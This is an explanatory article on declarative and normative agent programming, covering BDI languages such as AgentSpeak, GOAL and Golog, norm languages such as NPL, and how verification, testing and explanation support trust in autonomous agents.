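# Declarative and normative programming of autonomous agents, and how to show that the result can be trusted

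## Agents, written rules and evidence of trustworthiness

An autonomous agent is a program that senses its environment and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. A developer can code its behaviour step by step or train it from data. In declarative agent programming, the developer instead writes down what the agent takes to be true, its goals and the plans it may use, and an interpreter works out each step while the agent runs. Normative programming adds norms, which are explicit statements of what the agent must, must not or may do. People can read such a program, and its language can have an exact mathematical meaning, so researchers have long hoped to show in advance how such an agent will behave. They have tried proof, exhaustive search, testing, simulation and reading the code. These methods do not all examine the same thing, which causes much confusion about what they establish.

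### The basic terms

The control program of a robot that vacuums a family's flat is an agent. It reads the bump sensor and the battery gauge and picks the next room to clean. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) defined an agent as a computing system that sits in an environment and acts there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Botti (2025) still recommends this classic definition in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*. "Flexibly" means that the agent reacts to changes promptly, takes the initiative and deals with other agents or people. Merely perceiving, deciding and acting in a loop is a much weaker requirement, which Botti illustrates with a thermostat.

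Autonomy means that an agent does not need constant human guidance. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy when it starts on the kitchen after breakfast without anyone pressing a button. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) describes scales from aerospace and the car industry that run from 1, essentially human control, to 5, where the system makes all the decisions. The paper places most of the systems then in use at the lower levels.

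A procedural program for a cleaning robot lists steps, such as "drive two metres, turn left, run the brush for forty seconds". A declarative one reads "every room should be clean; if the battery is low, the robot should be at its dock", and doesn't fix the order of the rooms. Ancona, Briola and colleagues (2026), in *25 Years of Declarative Agent Technologies in Italy*, describe the declarative approach as focusing on what needs doing rather than how to do it. In practice, agent languages mix the two. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give a typical rule in which an agent that has the goal of eating, and believes that it has money but no food, adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and records that it has eaten. The rule's conditions are declarative, but its body is a sequence of steps.

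Three more terms concern the evidence that an agent can be trusted. A specification is a precise statement of what the program has to do, for instance "the robot never runs its brush in the bedroom between ten at night and seven in the morning". Verification checks that the program meets its specification, which in this example means that no possible run of the program has the brush running in the bedroom during those hours. Validation checks that the specification captures what people need. It may show the developer that the quiet hours are too short because one parent works nights and sleeps until noon.

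Verification can succeed even when validation fails, because an agent can meet a specification that doesn't capture what is needed. Fisher, Dennis and Webster faced this problem with unmanned aircraft, which regulators want to be equivalent to aircraft with a pilot on board. They admit that equivalence to a human pilot is very hard to specify, so they verified an agent against three rules from the British Rules of the Air, including one that requires an aircraft meeting another head-on to turn right. Verifying the agent against these rules can't show whether they come close to covering what a competent pilot does, which is a question for validation.

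### Trusted and trustworthy

Mousavi and colleagues define trust roughly as people's belief that a system will help them towards their goals, especially in uncertain and risky situations. Trust in this sense is an attitude. A family may trust a robot vacuum cleaner because it has a cheerful voice, or because it has gone a month without breaking anything. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and developers can give evidence of it that a stranger could inspect. Either can occur without the other. A family may leave a thoroughly verified robot unused because the grandmother dislikes it, or happily use one whose last software update nobody tested.

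For an ordinary machine, evidence of trustworthiness is mostly evidence of reliability. Mousavi and colleagues argue that a system that makes its own decisions also needs *beneficiality*, meaning that its decisions must be for the user's benefit. Their example is the killer robot in *The Terminator*, which people would prefer to be unreliable. I think real systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows are a more useful example for engineers.

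It is hard to find evidence of what a neural network or genetic algorithm aims at, because the reasons for its actions are often opaque. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore favour "rational agents", which have explicit reasons for their choices and can give them on request. In a declarative program, the goals are written in the code. But a goal's name alone doesn't prove what the program does, since a programmer can give the name "protect the children" to a plan that does nothing to protect them.

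Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, warned early on that labels such as "belief" and "commitment" could be arbitrary. If they were, he wrote, one could swap them, or call the two components F112 and F358. He set three conditions for using a mental word about part of a machine. There must be a precise theory of the mental category, with a clear semantics and a fair match to ordinary usage; someone must demonstrate that the component obeys the theory, which is in effect a demand for verification; and the theory must be useful for designing or analysing the machine.

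### Model, program and deployed system

If a manufacturer announces that its vacuum cleaner "has been proved" never to fall down the stairs, the claim could be about any of three things.

A model of the agent is a simplified description, for example four rooms, a battery that is either full or low, and arrows for the permitted moves. The agent's source program is the text that the interpreter executes. The deployed system includes the interpreter, the motors, a dusty cliff sensor and a staircase that the designers never saw. The programmer can introduce a fault in the code that the model does not have. Even a correct program can drive a robot down the stairs if the sensor reports floor where there is none.

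The techniques differ in which of these they reach:

- Theorem proving examines the source program, or a model of it, as a mathematical object from whose definition someone derives the property by logical inference.
- Model checking examines every reachable state of a finite model or, in some tools, every execution of the source program itself.
- Testing examines the running program, or the whole deployed system, on inputs that a tester has chosen.
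- Simulation examines the program, or a model of it, at work in a model of its surroundings.
- Code review examines the source text, which people read without having to run it.

Ancona and colleagues instead divide verification methods by coverage. Model checking and theorem proving are exhaustive, meaning they cover all possible executions. Testing covers only a subset, as does runtime verification, in which a separate program monitors the system as it runs. Even an exhaustive method covers only the object it examines. An exhaustive search of a four-room model covers the whole model but nothing the model leaves out, such as dust in the real rooms.

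Exhaustive methods are feasible for agents because engineers build many autonomous systems in layers. In the design that Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe, an agent at the top makes the discrete choices, a control layer below it handles continuous movement, and the hardware interacts with the physical world. A robot's possible positions are practically endless, but the agent rarely bases a decision on an exact sensor value. Instead, it receives an alert that a threshold has or has not been reached, and there are few enough combinations of these alerts to explore them all. Fisher, Dennis and Webster recommend mathematical analysis and testing in simulated environments for the control layer, and testing in real environments for the hardware.

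They therefore verify the agent's choices rather than the effects of those choices. One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. This property still holds if the robot leaves behind a survivor whom its sensors could not detect under the rubble. To reach a stronger conclusion, they add assumptions. If the sensors detect people accurately and the motors work, then the robot will find the person or the area really is empty. These assumptions cover the gap between the program and the deployed system, and each needs its own evidence.

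They defend this on two grounds. First, nobody can build a perfect model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. Second, we judge people in a similar way. A pilot who weighs all the available information and competently takes the safest option has behaved safely, even if things go wrong. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the comparison helps in assigning blame but the person under the rubble still needs the robot to find her. They in effect concede this by splitting the old question of whether a system is correct into two. One is whether it chooses correctly given its beliefs, and the other is how accurate those beliefs are. They say that their article deals only with the first. Mousavi and colleagues, including Fisher and Dennis, later concluded that no single verification technique is enough and that developers need several that corroborate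 one another.

### From Shoham to the language model

Describing machines in mental terms is older than agent programming. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1971 that we can often predict a complex system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it. Shoham adopted this view and added that the description must also be useful. In Shoham's example, one can coherently regard a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but this "does not buy us anything", because we already understand switches.

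Shoham later recalled coining the term "agent-oriented programming" in 1989, and he published the full account in 1993. He moved the mental terms out of the analysis and into the programming language. He started from object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of modules that exchange messages and the programmer may give those modules any internal state. Shoham restricted the state to beliefs, commitments, capabilities and choices, and sorted the messages into types such as informing, requesting and promising. In one of his scenarios, a welding robot in a car plant turns down an urgent job because it conflicts with a promise to another worker, who then refuses to release the robot from that promise. He also defined a small language, AGENT-0, with a working interpreter, but acknowledged that he had not yet supplied the complete system he had in mind.

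A second line of work began with the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced in 1987 and which selected ready-made plans in response to events. In 1996 Anand Rao condensed its main features into AgentSpeak(L), a small abstract language in the style of logic programming. An AgentSpeak agent repeatedly takes in events, picks a plan and carries out a step of it. Rao wanted to connect working systems with theoretical logics of belief, desire and intention (BDI). Others later gave the language a full formal semantics and practical interpreters, of which Jason is the best known. Fisher, Dennis and Webster call AgentSpeak the key ancestor of most later agent languages, including Gwendolen, which they used to write and verify their own examples.

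The workshops on Declarative Agent Languages and Technologies, which ran for ten editions, began in Melbourne on 15 July 2003. The announcement of DALT (2003) gave the growing complexity of agent systems as the reason for holding the workshop, and called for technologies that make such systems predictable and verifiable. Ancona and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 453 papers from the Italian Workshop on Objects and Agents between 2000 and 2024. They found 107 on declarative agent technologies in a broad sense, of which 13 dealt with formal verification. That proportion is low for a field that advertises verifiability as a main advantage, although it comes from a keyword search of papers from one national workshop.

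By 2026 the word "agent" usually refers to a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, decides what to do and calls other software to do it. Botti complains that "agentic AI" is a new label for an old subject, and that its users risk reinventing decades of work on communication and coordination. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, accept part of the blame on behalf of the older field, which they say failed to communicate its results. They describe traditional agents as controllable but limited, because somebody has to put in all the knowledge by hand. Agents built on language models, they say, can come up with a decision in any situation, but the decision is sometimes unexpected and harmful.

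Dignum and Dignum give the example of an agent asked to book flights to a conference. The first time, it books a return flight after the last session. The next time, it books one for the morning of the last day, because that flight is on sale. They grant that a careful prompt would prevent this, and that a traditional agent also fails when its user forgets to state a requirement. They object that nobody can guarantee how the component's outputs relate to its inputs, which would remain true even if the model picked the right flight far more often. They add that an unwanted action is in some sense worse than none, because other agents may build on it before anyone notices, whereas an agent with no suitable action can simply ask the user. That seems right for booking flights, but stopping to ask also has a drawback for the earthquake robot.

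Several groups now propose combining traditional agents with language models. Dignum and Dignum would start from a traditional agent and let a language model fill in particular parts, such as the practical details of a complex action, while the agent checks that the expected result occurred. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes experience combining language models with agent programming. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares Shoham's work and the BDI tradition with current commercial toolkits, which already offer guardrails, human approval and tracing. It also explores how the boundaries of responsibility in such systems could become explicit constructs in a programming language. Other developers leave the model in charge but constrain it with policies, which are machine-readable rules that determine which actions it may take.

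*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) uses BDI terms to divide the work between a generative model, which may propose beliefs and draft plans, and the surrounding architecture, which must adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. In the flat, a language model might suggest vacuuming the balcony, and a written rule would reject the plan because the balcony has no railing. Proof and exhaustive search can then be applied to the rule, provided that they allow for any suggestion the model could make.

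## Declarative agent programs built from beliefs, goals and plans

A program in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style consists mostly of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition for its use and a body of steps. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) distinguishes three uses of the term BDI: the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners, a logic in which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff gave belief, goal and intention exact meanings, and a family of programming tools. The tools use these terms rather loosely. Winikoff and Cranefield warn in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014) that goals are not a basic concept in most of them. The agent handles a new goal as an event, like a changed belief, and responds by running a plan.

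### From an event to an action

Winikoff and Cranefield use the example of an agent that has to get home. Its programmer has written three plans for the event "achieve goal go-home":

- The train plan applies when the agent believes that a train is imminent. The agent walks to the station, checks that the train is running on time, catches it and walks home.
- The bicycle plan applies when it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle. Its only step is to cycle home.
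- The bus plan always applies. The agent walks to the bus stop, checks that the buses are running, catches one and walks home.

When the event occurs, the interpreter goes through the following cycle:

1. It takes in the event, which may come from outside or from a plan that is already running.
2. It collects the relevant plans, meaning those whose triggering event matches. Here all three match.
3. It checks the condition of each relevant plan against the agent's current beliefs. The plans that pass are the applicable plans. If none passes, the event has failed, and so has any plan that posted it.
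4. It selects one applicable plan and executes the body. Each step is either an action or a new event, which starts the same cycle one level down. A plan that the agent has committed to in this way is an intention.
5. If a step fails, the whole plan fails. The interpreter then checks the conditions of the untried plans again and selects another. The event fails only when no untried plan is applicable.

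Suppose a train is due and it is raining. The train and bus plans are both applicable, and the interpreter selects the train plan. The agent walks to the station and finds that the trains are late, so the plan fails at its second step. It is still raining, which leaves only the bus plan. The agent walks to the bus stop and discovers a strike. If the rain has stopped by now, the bicycle plan is applicable, although it was not when the agent set out.

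When the trains are late and the buses are on strike, this program's behaviour comes from three separate plans and the order in which problems occur, not from a line written for that case. A programmer could add a taxi plan without changing the others, and Winikoff and Cranefield regard this modularity as a key reason that BDI programs are flexible.

The same example also contains a mistake that is easy to miss, because each of the three plans looks right when read alone. The bicycle plan requires only that the agent has a bicycle, which is enough where the agent sets out. But the agent is now at a bus stop, and the bicycle may still be where the agent left it. Winikoff and Cranefield make the general point that achieving a goal may be different after a failed plan has already performed some actions.

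Trying the remaining plans is perhaps the most common way to handle failure, but there are others. Jason posts a failure event, and the programmer can write a plan to handle it. 3APL and 2APL let the programmer write repair rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. Both methods are more flexible but require the programmer to specify more.

The interpreter tracks whether a plan succeeded, which is different from whether the agent behaved correctly. Winikoff and Cranefield imagine a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green, so its plan succeeds although its behaviour is clearly wrong. An agent that has to route cars across a bridge behaves correctly if it gives up when an accident has blocked the bridge, even though its plan fails.

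### AgentSpeak on a small robot

AgentSpeak puts the three parts of a plan on one line, with a colon before the condition and an arrow before the body. Halakou, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms*, used it to steer a two-wheeled robot with 264 kB of working memory along the lines of a maze. At each intersection the program posts the goal `make_decision`, for which it has five plans. These are the ones for turning left, turning right and turning round:

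```
+!make_decision : path_left  <- turn_left.
+!make_decision : path_right <- turn_right.
+!make_decision              <- rotate_180.
```

The sign `+!` marks the arrival of a new goal. Words such as `path_left` are beliefs that the robot forms from its line sensors. The last plan has no condition, so it always applies. The program also has a plan for stopping at the finish, listed before these, and one for going straight on, listed between the left and right turns. Together the five plans express the left-hand rule for mazes, which is to turn left where possible, otherwise go straight on, otherwise turn right, and turn round at a dead end.

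At a crossing with a path to the left and a path to the right, all three of the plans shown here are applicable, even the one that turns the robot round. The robot turns left only if the interpreter takes the first applicable plan in the written order. Winikoff and Cranefield note that platforms differ in how they select a plan. On a platform that chose at random, the same five plans would sometimes send the robot back the way it came. The program is therefore a little less declarative than it looks, because the order of its plans can affect what the robot does.

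The robot solved the maze in 59 seconds and 287 cycles. Selecting a plan took 0.024 milliseconds on average and never more than 0.153. Executing the intention took 197 milliseconds on average and 3.7 seconds at the longest. Halakou and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is fast enough for real-time use on cheap hardware, and the figures support this for one small maze. But 287 cycles at 197 milliseconds each take about 57 seconds, nearly the whole run, so each cycle seems to wait until its action has ended. If something changed at the start of a long straight, the agent might need more than three seconds to notice, however quickly it then chose a plan.

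### Goals that describe a state

In both examples a goal is little more than the name of a task. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues call this a goal-to-do and contrast it with a goal-to-be, which describes a state the agent wants to reach. Logicians had been studying goals-to-be while programming languages offered only goals-to-do, so nobody could use the logics to reason about the programs. De Boer and colleagues designed the language GOAL to close this gap, and supplied a logic for proving properties of GOAL programs.

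A GOAL agent has a set of beliefs and a set of goals, both in the same logical language, and rules that connect them to actions. Three of the four rules of a shopping agent read as follows, where `B` stands for "the agent believes" and `G` for "the agent has the goal":

```
B(current_website(Am.com)) ∧ ¬B(in_cart(book)) ∧ G(bought(book))
    → do(search(book))
B(current_website(book)) ∧ G(bought(book))
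    → do(put_in_shopping_cart(book))
B(in_cart(book)) ∧ G(bought(book))
    → do(pay_cart)
```

The agent starts with the goal of having bought two books, one by Dennett and one by Bratman. Each of its rules permits only one action, after which the agent checks its beliefs and goals again. The program doesn't fix which book the agent finds first or whether it pays for them together.

By definition, a GOAL agent cannot have a goal that it believes is already achieved. Once an action leads the agent to believe that it has bought the book, the goal of buying it disappears. De Boer and colleagues call this policy blind commitment, meaning that the agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved it. GOAL's website still gives this as the default, which the programmer can override with an explicit `drop` action. The language now also has modules and a choice of logical notations for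 the agent's knowledge.

With this kind of goal, the agent on its way home needs no separate mechanism for handling failure. If the train is late, the agent still has the goal of being at home, and any rule whose condition holds can supply the next action. In the BDI cycle described earlier, by contrast, the go-home event ends as soon as the last step of a plan returns success, whether or not the agent is at home.

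Blind commitment has its own weaknesses, because the agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. If the shop confirms the purchase and the bank then declines the payment, the agent has already dropped the goal. If the book is out of print, the agent keeps the goal forever unless the programmer has provided for this. GOAL deliberately allows conflicting goals. An agent may have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema, since it can achieve one after the other, and this does not give it the goal of being in both places at once.

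### Golog, DALI and answer set programming

Several other languages apply logic to agents without the BDI cycle. Hector Levesque, Raymond Reiter and colleagues published Golog in 1997. It builds on the situation calculus, a logical language for describing a changing world, where a statement such as "it is raining" can be true in one situation and false in another. The programmer writes axioms that define when each action is possible and what it changes, then writes a program that may leave some choices open. For the journey home, the program could offer train, bicycle or bus and require the agent to end up at home. The interpreter can work out from the axioms which choice gets the agent home before the agent acts.

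Failure therefore has different consequences in the two families. When a search through possible journeys reaches a dead end, the interpreter discards that journey and tries another. When a BDI agent's train plan fails, the agent has already walked to the station. Winikoff and Cranefield draw the same contrast between BDI systems and planning programs in general. The distinction is not absolute, since IndiGolog, a later version of Golog, mixes search with sensing and execution.

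ConGolog extends Golog with concurrent processes. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) sets out its semantics in terms of two predicates. *Trans*(δ, s, δ′, s′) holds if one step of program δ in situation s may lead to situation s′ with δ′ still to run, and *Final*(δ, s) holds if δ may stop in s. Both are written in the same logic as the axioms about the world, so a proof can combine facts about the program's steps with facts about the effects of its actions.

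DALI, a language developed in Italy, extends Prolog with rules that react to events, which can come from outside the agent or be conclusions it has drawn itself. These rules make DALI closer to AgentSpeak than Golog is, but the behaviour comes from logical inference over events rather than from a library of plans that the agent commits to. Answer set programming is further from AgentSpeak. The programmer states rules and constraints, and a solver computes sets of facts that satisfy all of them. If the rules describe a planning problem, each set is a complete plan. The solver doesn't sense or act, so another program has to call it and carry out the result. In the same broad family, *Logical Robots* (2026) applies the logic language Logica to teams of robots.

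### The exact meaning of one step

Phrases such as "selects an applicable plan" are good enough for a programmer but not for a proof. An operational semantics replaces them with rules that define which step a program may take next from each state. de Silva (2020), in *An Operational Semantics for True Concurrency in BDI Agent Systems*, gives such rules for an extension of CAN, a research language in the AgentSpeak tradition. His rule for selecting a plan looks like this, without the log of past actions and the handling of variables:

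```
        ψ : P ∈ Δ        B ⊨ ψ
-------------------------------------------
[B, e : Δ]   →   [B, P ▷ e : Δ \ {ψ : P}]
```

The step below the line is allowed if everything above the line holds. B is the agent's set of beliefs, e is the event, and Δ is the set of relevant plans that the agent has not yet tried. ψ : P is a plan with condition ψ and body P, and B ⊨ ψ means that the condition follows from the beliefs. Below the line, the agent moves to a state in which it executes P and keeps the other plans in reserve. The sign ▷ means "do what is on the left, and if that fails, try what is on the right".

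On the journey home, Δ at first contains all three plans, and B contains the beliefs that a train is imminent and that it is raining. The selection rule allows the agent to choose the train plan or the bus plan, but not the bicycle plan. If it chooses the train plan, the bicycle and bus plans stay in reserve. When the agent gets stuck at the station, a second rule removes the failed body, and the selection rule applies again to the two remaining plans, using the current beliefs in B.

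The rule settles some details that the informal description leaves vague. For example, an agent can't try the same plan twice for one event, because the rule removes the plan from Δ. Other details are left open on purpose, such as which of two applicable plans comes first. A proof that no run allowed by the rule leads to some disaster also covers an interpreter that always takes the first plan, since the rule allows all of that interpreter's runs. But the rule doesn't imply that the maze robot turns left where it can. Proving that would require a semantics that includes the order of the lines.

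### Intentions that overlap in time

An agent often has several intentions at once. In most formal semantics, the agent alternates between them, one step at a time. De Silva and Mycroft (2022) argue in *Toward trustworthy programming for autonomous concurrent systems* that this is no longer adequate, because even phones and low-cost computers now have several processor cores, which autonomous systems could use to pursue several goals simultaneously. They compare five ways of executing two tasks of four operations each, ranging from finishing one task before starting the other to letting the operations overlap freely. They doubt that splitting each operation into a start and an end, as some researchers do to imitate overlap, fully captures concurrency.

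De Silva's 2020 paper shows why the difference matters with the example of a workshop that engraves wooden spheres. A fixture turns the sphere twice about each of two axes, which takes 20 seconds in all. Meanwhile, a robot arm changes to its milling tool if necessary and then mills for 20 seconds, and a camera records everything. The tool must cut while the sphere turns, but a semantics that allows only one action at a time lets the arm mill only before or after the turning, so it can't describe the job or support a proof about it.

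His own semantics allows the overlap, and he proves that it still permits every behaviour that taking turns would produce. To achieve this, it forbids two concurrent branches from sharing variables, and neither may change a fact that the other checks or changes. Each branch works on its own copy of the beliefs, and the semantics merges the copies afterwards. These strict conditions suit the spheres, but they exclude much of what makes concurrency difficult, such as one intention draining the battery that another relies on. De Silva and Mycroft list as an open problem how to model intentions that interact through shared beliefs while the sensors keep changing those beliefs, and how much of the resulting language anyone could still verify.

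JACK, a commercial BDI platform, already offers four definitions of success for a concurrent program, ranging from one branch succeeding to all of them succeeding. *Concurrency Model of BDI Programming Frameworks* (2024) finds that frameworks often hide from developers how they handle concurrency, and argues that developers should be able to choose. According to *On the external concurrency of current BDI frameworks for MAS* (2024), the research literature deals mainly with how intentions take turns and rarely with intentions that run in parallel.

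The issue arises even in the maze robot. After reading its sensors at an intersection, the robot runs the steps `!!make_decision; !!solve_maze`. Each `!!` starts a separate intention, one to make the turn and another to carry on through the maze. Halakou and colleagues write that a separate intention typically begins at once, within the same cycle, but the program text does not guarantee that the turn comes first. The program also launches the second intention after deciding to stop at the finish. The robot did stop in the demonstration, but whether it must do so depends on the scheduler, the sensors and the C++ code behind `stop`.

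### Should people write the decisions or let the agent learn them?

Supporters of agent programming use these languages to argue that machine learning should not take over an agent's decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. A BDI program describes the agent in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions, which people already use to explain each other's behaviour.
2. The agent commits itself to plans for recorded reasons, so people can find out why it acted and predict what it will do next.
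3. The language has an exact semantics and leaves out low-level detail, so it is feasible to check that the agent chooses correctly in all circumstances.
4. Learned behaviour is often opaque and comes without such guarantees.
5. Where an agent's mistakes can hurt people, this lack of transparency is likely to stand in the way of its use.

They conclude that people should write the high-level decisions and leave learning to subordinate parts of the system. De Silva and Mycroft spell out the second step. A user puzzled by an action could ask which goals the agent had, which intention it had formed for a goal, why it had formed that intention and not another, and finally why it held a certain belief.

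The first two steps are claims about people, and Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) tested similar claims in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. They asked 33 students and academics to read about a kitchen robot that does something unexpected. In one scenario, the robot has to load cups into the dishwasher but goes to open the door first, because it can't do so while holding anything. The participants rated possible explanations from 1 (useless) to 5 (very useful). Explanations that gave the conditions behind the robot's choice scored 4.38 on average. A longer list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, a list of its intentions 3.34, and the overall goal alone 1.59.

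This partly supports the argument. A BDI program states each plan's conditions explicitly, and Wang and colleagues wrote an algorithm for Jason that picks out the ones that matter. But naming only the goal hardly helped participants, a list of intentions was only moderately useful, and participants read short English sentences rather than programs. The study also didn't include a robot with learned behaviour, so it doesn't show which kind is easier to understand. Two small earlier studies, reported by Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, had somewhat different results. People often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal, though in one of the studies the preferred explanations were also longer and more detailed.

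Rules that are readable one by one may still interact unpredictably, as with the bicycle left behind and the maze robot's two intentions. Winikoff and Cranefield counted the possible runs of BDI programs and found far more than in procedural programs of similar size. A reader who understands every line can also miss a simple mistake. In the printed version of the GOAL shopping agent, the rules test a belief called `current_website`, but the initial beliefs use `current_webpage`. The intended meaning is obvious, but an interpreter running the program as printed would find no rule to apply, and the agent would never leave its user's home page.

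This objection seriously weakens the second step, because being able to read the rules does not enable people to predict what the agent will do. It weakens the third step less. A tool that explored the shopping agent's possible runs would find the fault at the first step of execution, because the semantics defines what the printed text does, not what a charitable reader takes it to mean. The third step is weaker where intentions run concurrently, because the semantics is then incomplete.

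Another objection is the work required, because somebody has to foresee each situation, write a plan for it and get the condition right. The maze robot needed eight plans for a world made of lines and intersections, as well as C++ code for sensing and moving. Winikoff and Cranefield cite industrial experience that adopting BDI lowered development costs, but this isn't a comparison with training an agent from data. Some researchers try to automate the work, as in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025). Generated plans are still readable as a condition and a list of actions, but nobody can explain them by recalling what a programmer intended.

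Language models make the effort of writing declarative agent programs look greater. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes robots that take their decisions from a language-model agent. One gathered the objects from several tables onto a single table, used containers to save trips and recovered from an interruption. An outdoor robot, told to scan five places, first had to work out whether it was docked in its shelter and had enough battery. The paper's subtitle is "Flexible but still Fragile", and one remedy it suggests is a constraint that makes the robot look again when a scene is cluttered or a task has gone on for long. An AgentSpeak programmer would write the same kind of conditional rule. The paper also credits the robot's safe behaviour to the fact that the model could only make valid calls to a fixed set of functions, though it leaves malicious instructions out of its scope.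 This protection depends on which functions are in the set, because a valid call can still be the wrong one at that moment.

Robots increasingly get their beliefs from learned perception, but writing their decisions by hand can still make those decisions easier to explain. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a design, which they had not yet built, in which a BDI agent takes the executive decisions and machine learning is confined to narrower functions such as classifying images. They imagine a rover that inspects steel drums in a nuclear waste store. When it turns away from waypoint B and goes to waypoint C, the operator asks why. The rover answers that its sensors report an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles, and it can show the picture. If the picture contains only a shadow, the operator knows that the fault lies in the vision and not in the plan. A safety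 inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The agent would try out the instruction without moving and report that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow.

Written decisions help people tell a mistaken belief from a bad choice, but they can't make learned perception reliable. Beliefs and choices are also not fully separate. Whoever sets the classifier's confidence threshold for reporting an obstacle also decides how readily the rover turns back, and that threshold may not appear in any of the rover's plans.

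## Norms written as programs

The rover that inspects nuclear waste must not come too close to a drum. In a program made only of beliefs, goals and plans, the programmer has to build this rule into the condition of every plan that moves the rover, and a safety inspector has to check each of those plans for it. Normative programming states such rules separately, and an interpreter applies them to whatever the agent does. The rules can then also bind agents written by others.

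### The parts of a norm

A railway station where travellers need a ticket is enough to illustrate the vocabulary:

- An *obligation* requires an agent to bring about some state, such as having a ticket.
- A *prohibition* requires an agent to avoid some state, such as being on the platform without a ticket.
- A *permission* allows something, often as an exception. Station staff may stand on the platform without a ticket.
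- A *deadline* is the time or event by which the agent has to comply, for instance the departure of the train.
- A *sanction* is a consequence of a violation, such as a fine of ten euros.
- A *counts-as rule* gives a physical fact a meaning within an institution. Being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation, and a certain slip of printed paper counts as a ticket.

In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan combine most of these in one definition. A norm comes into effect when its condition becomes true. It then imposes an obligation or a prohibition that lasts until a deadline, and a violation brings a sanction.

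An obligation, like a goal, can describe a state to reach, but it stays in force even if the agent never adopts it. An agent can drop one of its own goals without violating anything. Norms also differ from hard-coded constraints. A lorry with a speed limiter can't exceed its limit, so there is no need for a rule about what happens if it does. The limit on a road sign is a norm because drivers can ignore it and the police can respond. Preferences only rank outcomes. A traveller who prefers to have a ticket, but boards without one because the train is leaving, may have followed her preferences and still broken the norm that requires a ticket.

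*Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) observes that the specification of a robot's problem usually rules out illegal behaviour from the start, so programmers have no way to describe behaviour that is illegal but possible.

### A passenger without a ticket

A station can put a gate in front of the platform so that nobody can enter without a ticket, which is called regimentation. It can also let everybody in and fine those without a ticket, which is called enforcement. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues use a simulated station in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* to present a simplified version of their norm language. They leave the platform open because checking each passenger at the entrance would cause queues.

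A program in this language lists the initial facts, the effects of each action, and rules such as these:

```
Counts-as rules:  {at_platform, -ticket} ⇒ {viol1}
                  {in_train, -ticket}    ⇒ {viol⊥}
Sanction rules:   {viol1} ⇒ {fined10}
```

The minus sign means "not". When an agent attempts an action, the interpreter does the following:

1. It works out which physical facts would hold after the action.
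2. It applies the counts-as rules to those facts to find any violations.
3. If the violations include `viol⊥`, a symbol reserved for regimentation, it blocks the action and nothing changes.
4. Otherwise it carries out the action and applies the sanction rules, whose results become new facts in the environment.

A passenger who enters the platform without a ticket therefore gets a fine. If she then tries to board the train, the interpreter derives `viol⊥` and she stays on the platform. If she buys a ticket first, she can board. The interpreter recomputes the violations after every action, so `viol1` disappears once she has the ticket, but the fine remains.

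The programmer can switch from blocking to fining by replacing `viol⊥` with an ordinary symbol and adding a sanction rule for it. In their paper's introduction, Dastani and colleagues punish boarding without a ticket with a higher fine, but their program makes it impossible.

It is easy to prove that no passenger in this program ever travels without a ticket, because the initial state has no such passenger and the interpreter blocks every action that would produce one. But the proof covers only changes that agents make. If a ticket could expire while its owner was on the train, the forbidden state would arise without any action for the interpreter to block. Also, because `fined10` is either true or false, a second offence in a longer program would add no further fine unless some action had cleared the first.

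The passenger's own program can be in any language and need not contain the norms. The interpreter, however, must observe all her actions. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues point out in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that the same norm constructs can have different operational semantics depending on how the interpreter schedules them. If it checked for violations only after every second action, a passenger could enter without a ticket, buy one and avoid the fine.

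### Obligations with deadlines in NPL

The station's rules apply to one state at a time and have no deadlines. *A normative programming language for multi-agent organisations* (Jomi Hübner, Olivier Boissier and Rafael Bordini, 2011) introduced NPL, a language whose obligations do have deadlines. According to the documentation from moise-lang, the project behind the interpreter, an NPL obligation specifies who must comply, what they must bring about, a deadline, and a "while" condition that must keep holding for the obligation to stay active. The interpreter creates the obligation when the norm's condition becomes true. The obligation is fulfilled if the required state comes about in time and unfulfilled if the deadline comes first. It becomes inactive if the "while" condition stops holding, for instance because the person has left the job that carried the duty.

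NPL expresses regimentation with the consequence `fail`, which marks a set of facts as unacceptable, so the system should undo them. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, explain that NPL builds everything else from obligation and regimentation. A programmer can express a prohibition as a failure, or as somebody else's obligation to deal with the offence. Programmers don't need to state permissions, because an agent may do anything that no norm rules out.

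Few designers need to write NPL by hand. They can describe an organisation in Moise, a language for modelling roles, groups and goals. Software then translates the description into NPL, which is simpler to interpret. The JaCaMo framework, as Ancona and colleagues describe it, combines Moise with Jason for the agents and CArtAgO for the objects in their environment.

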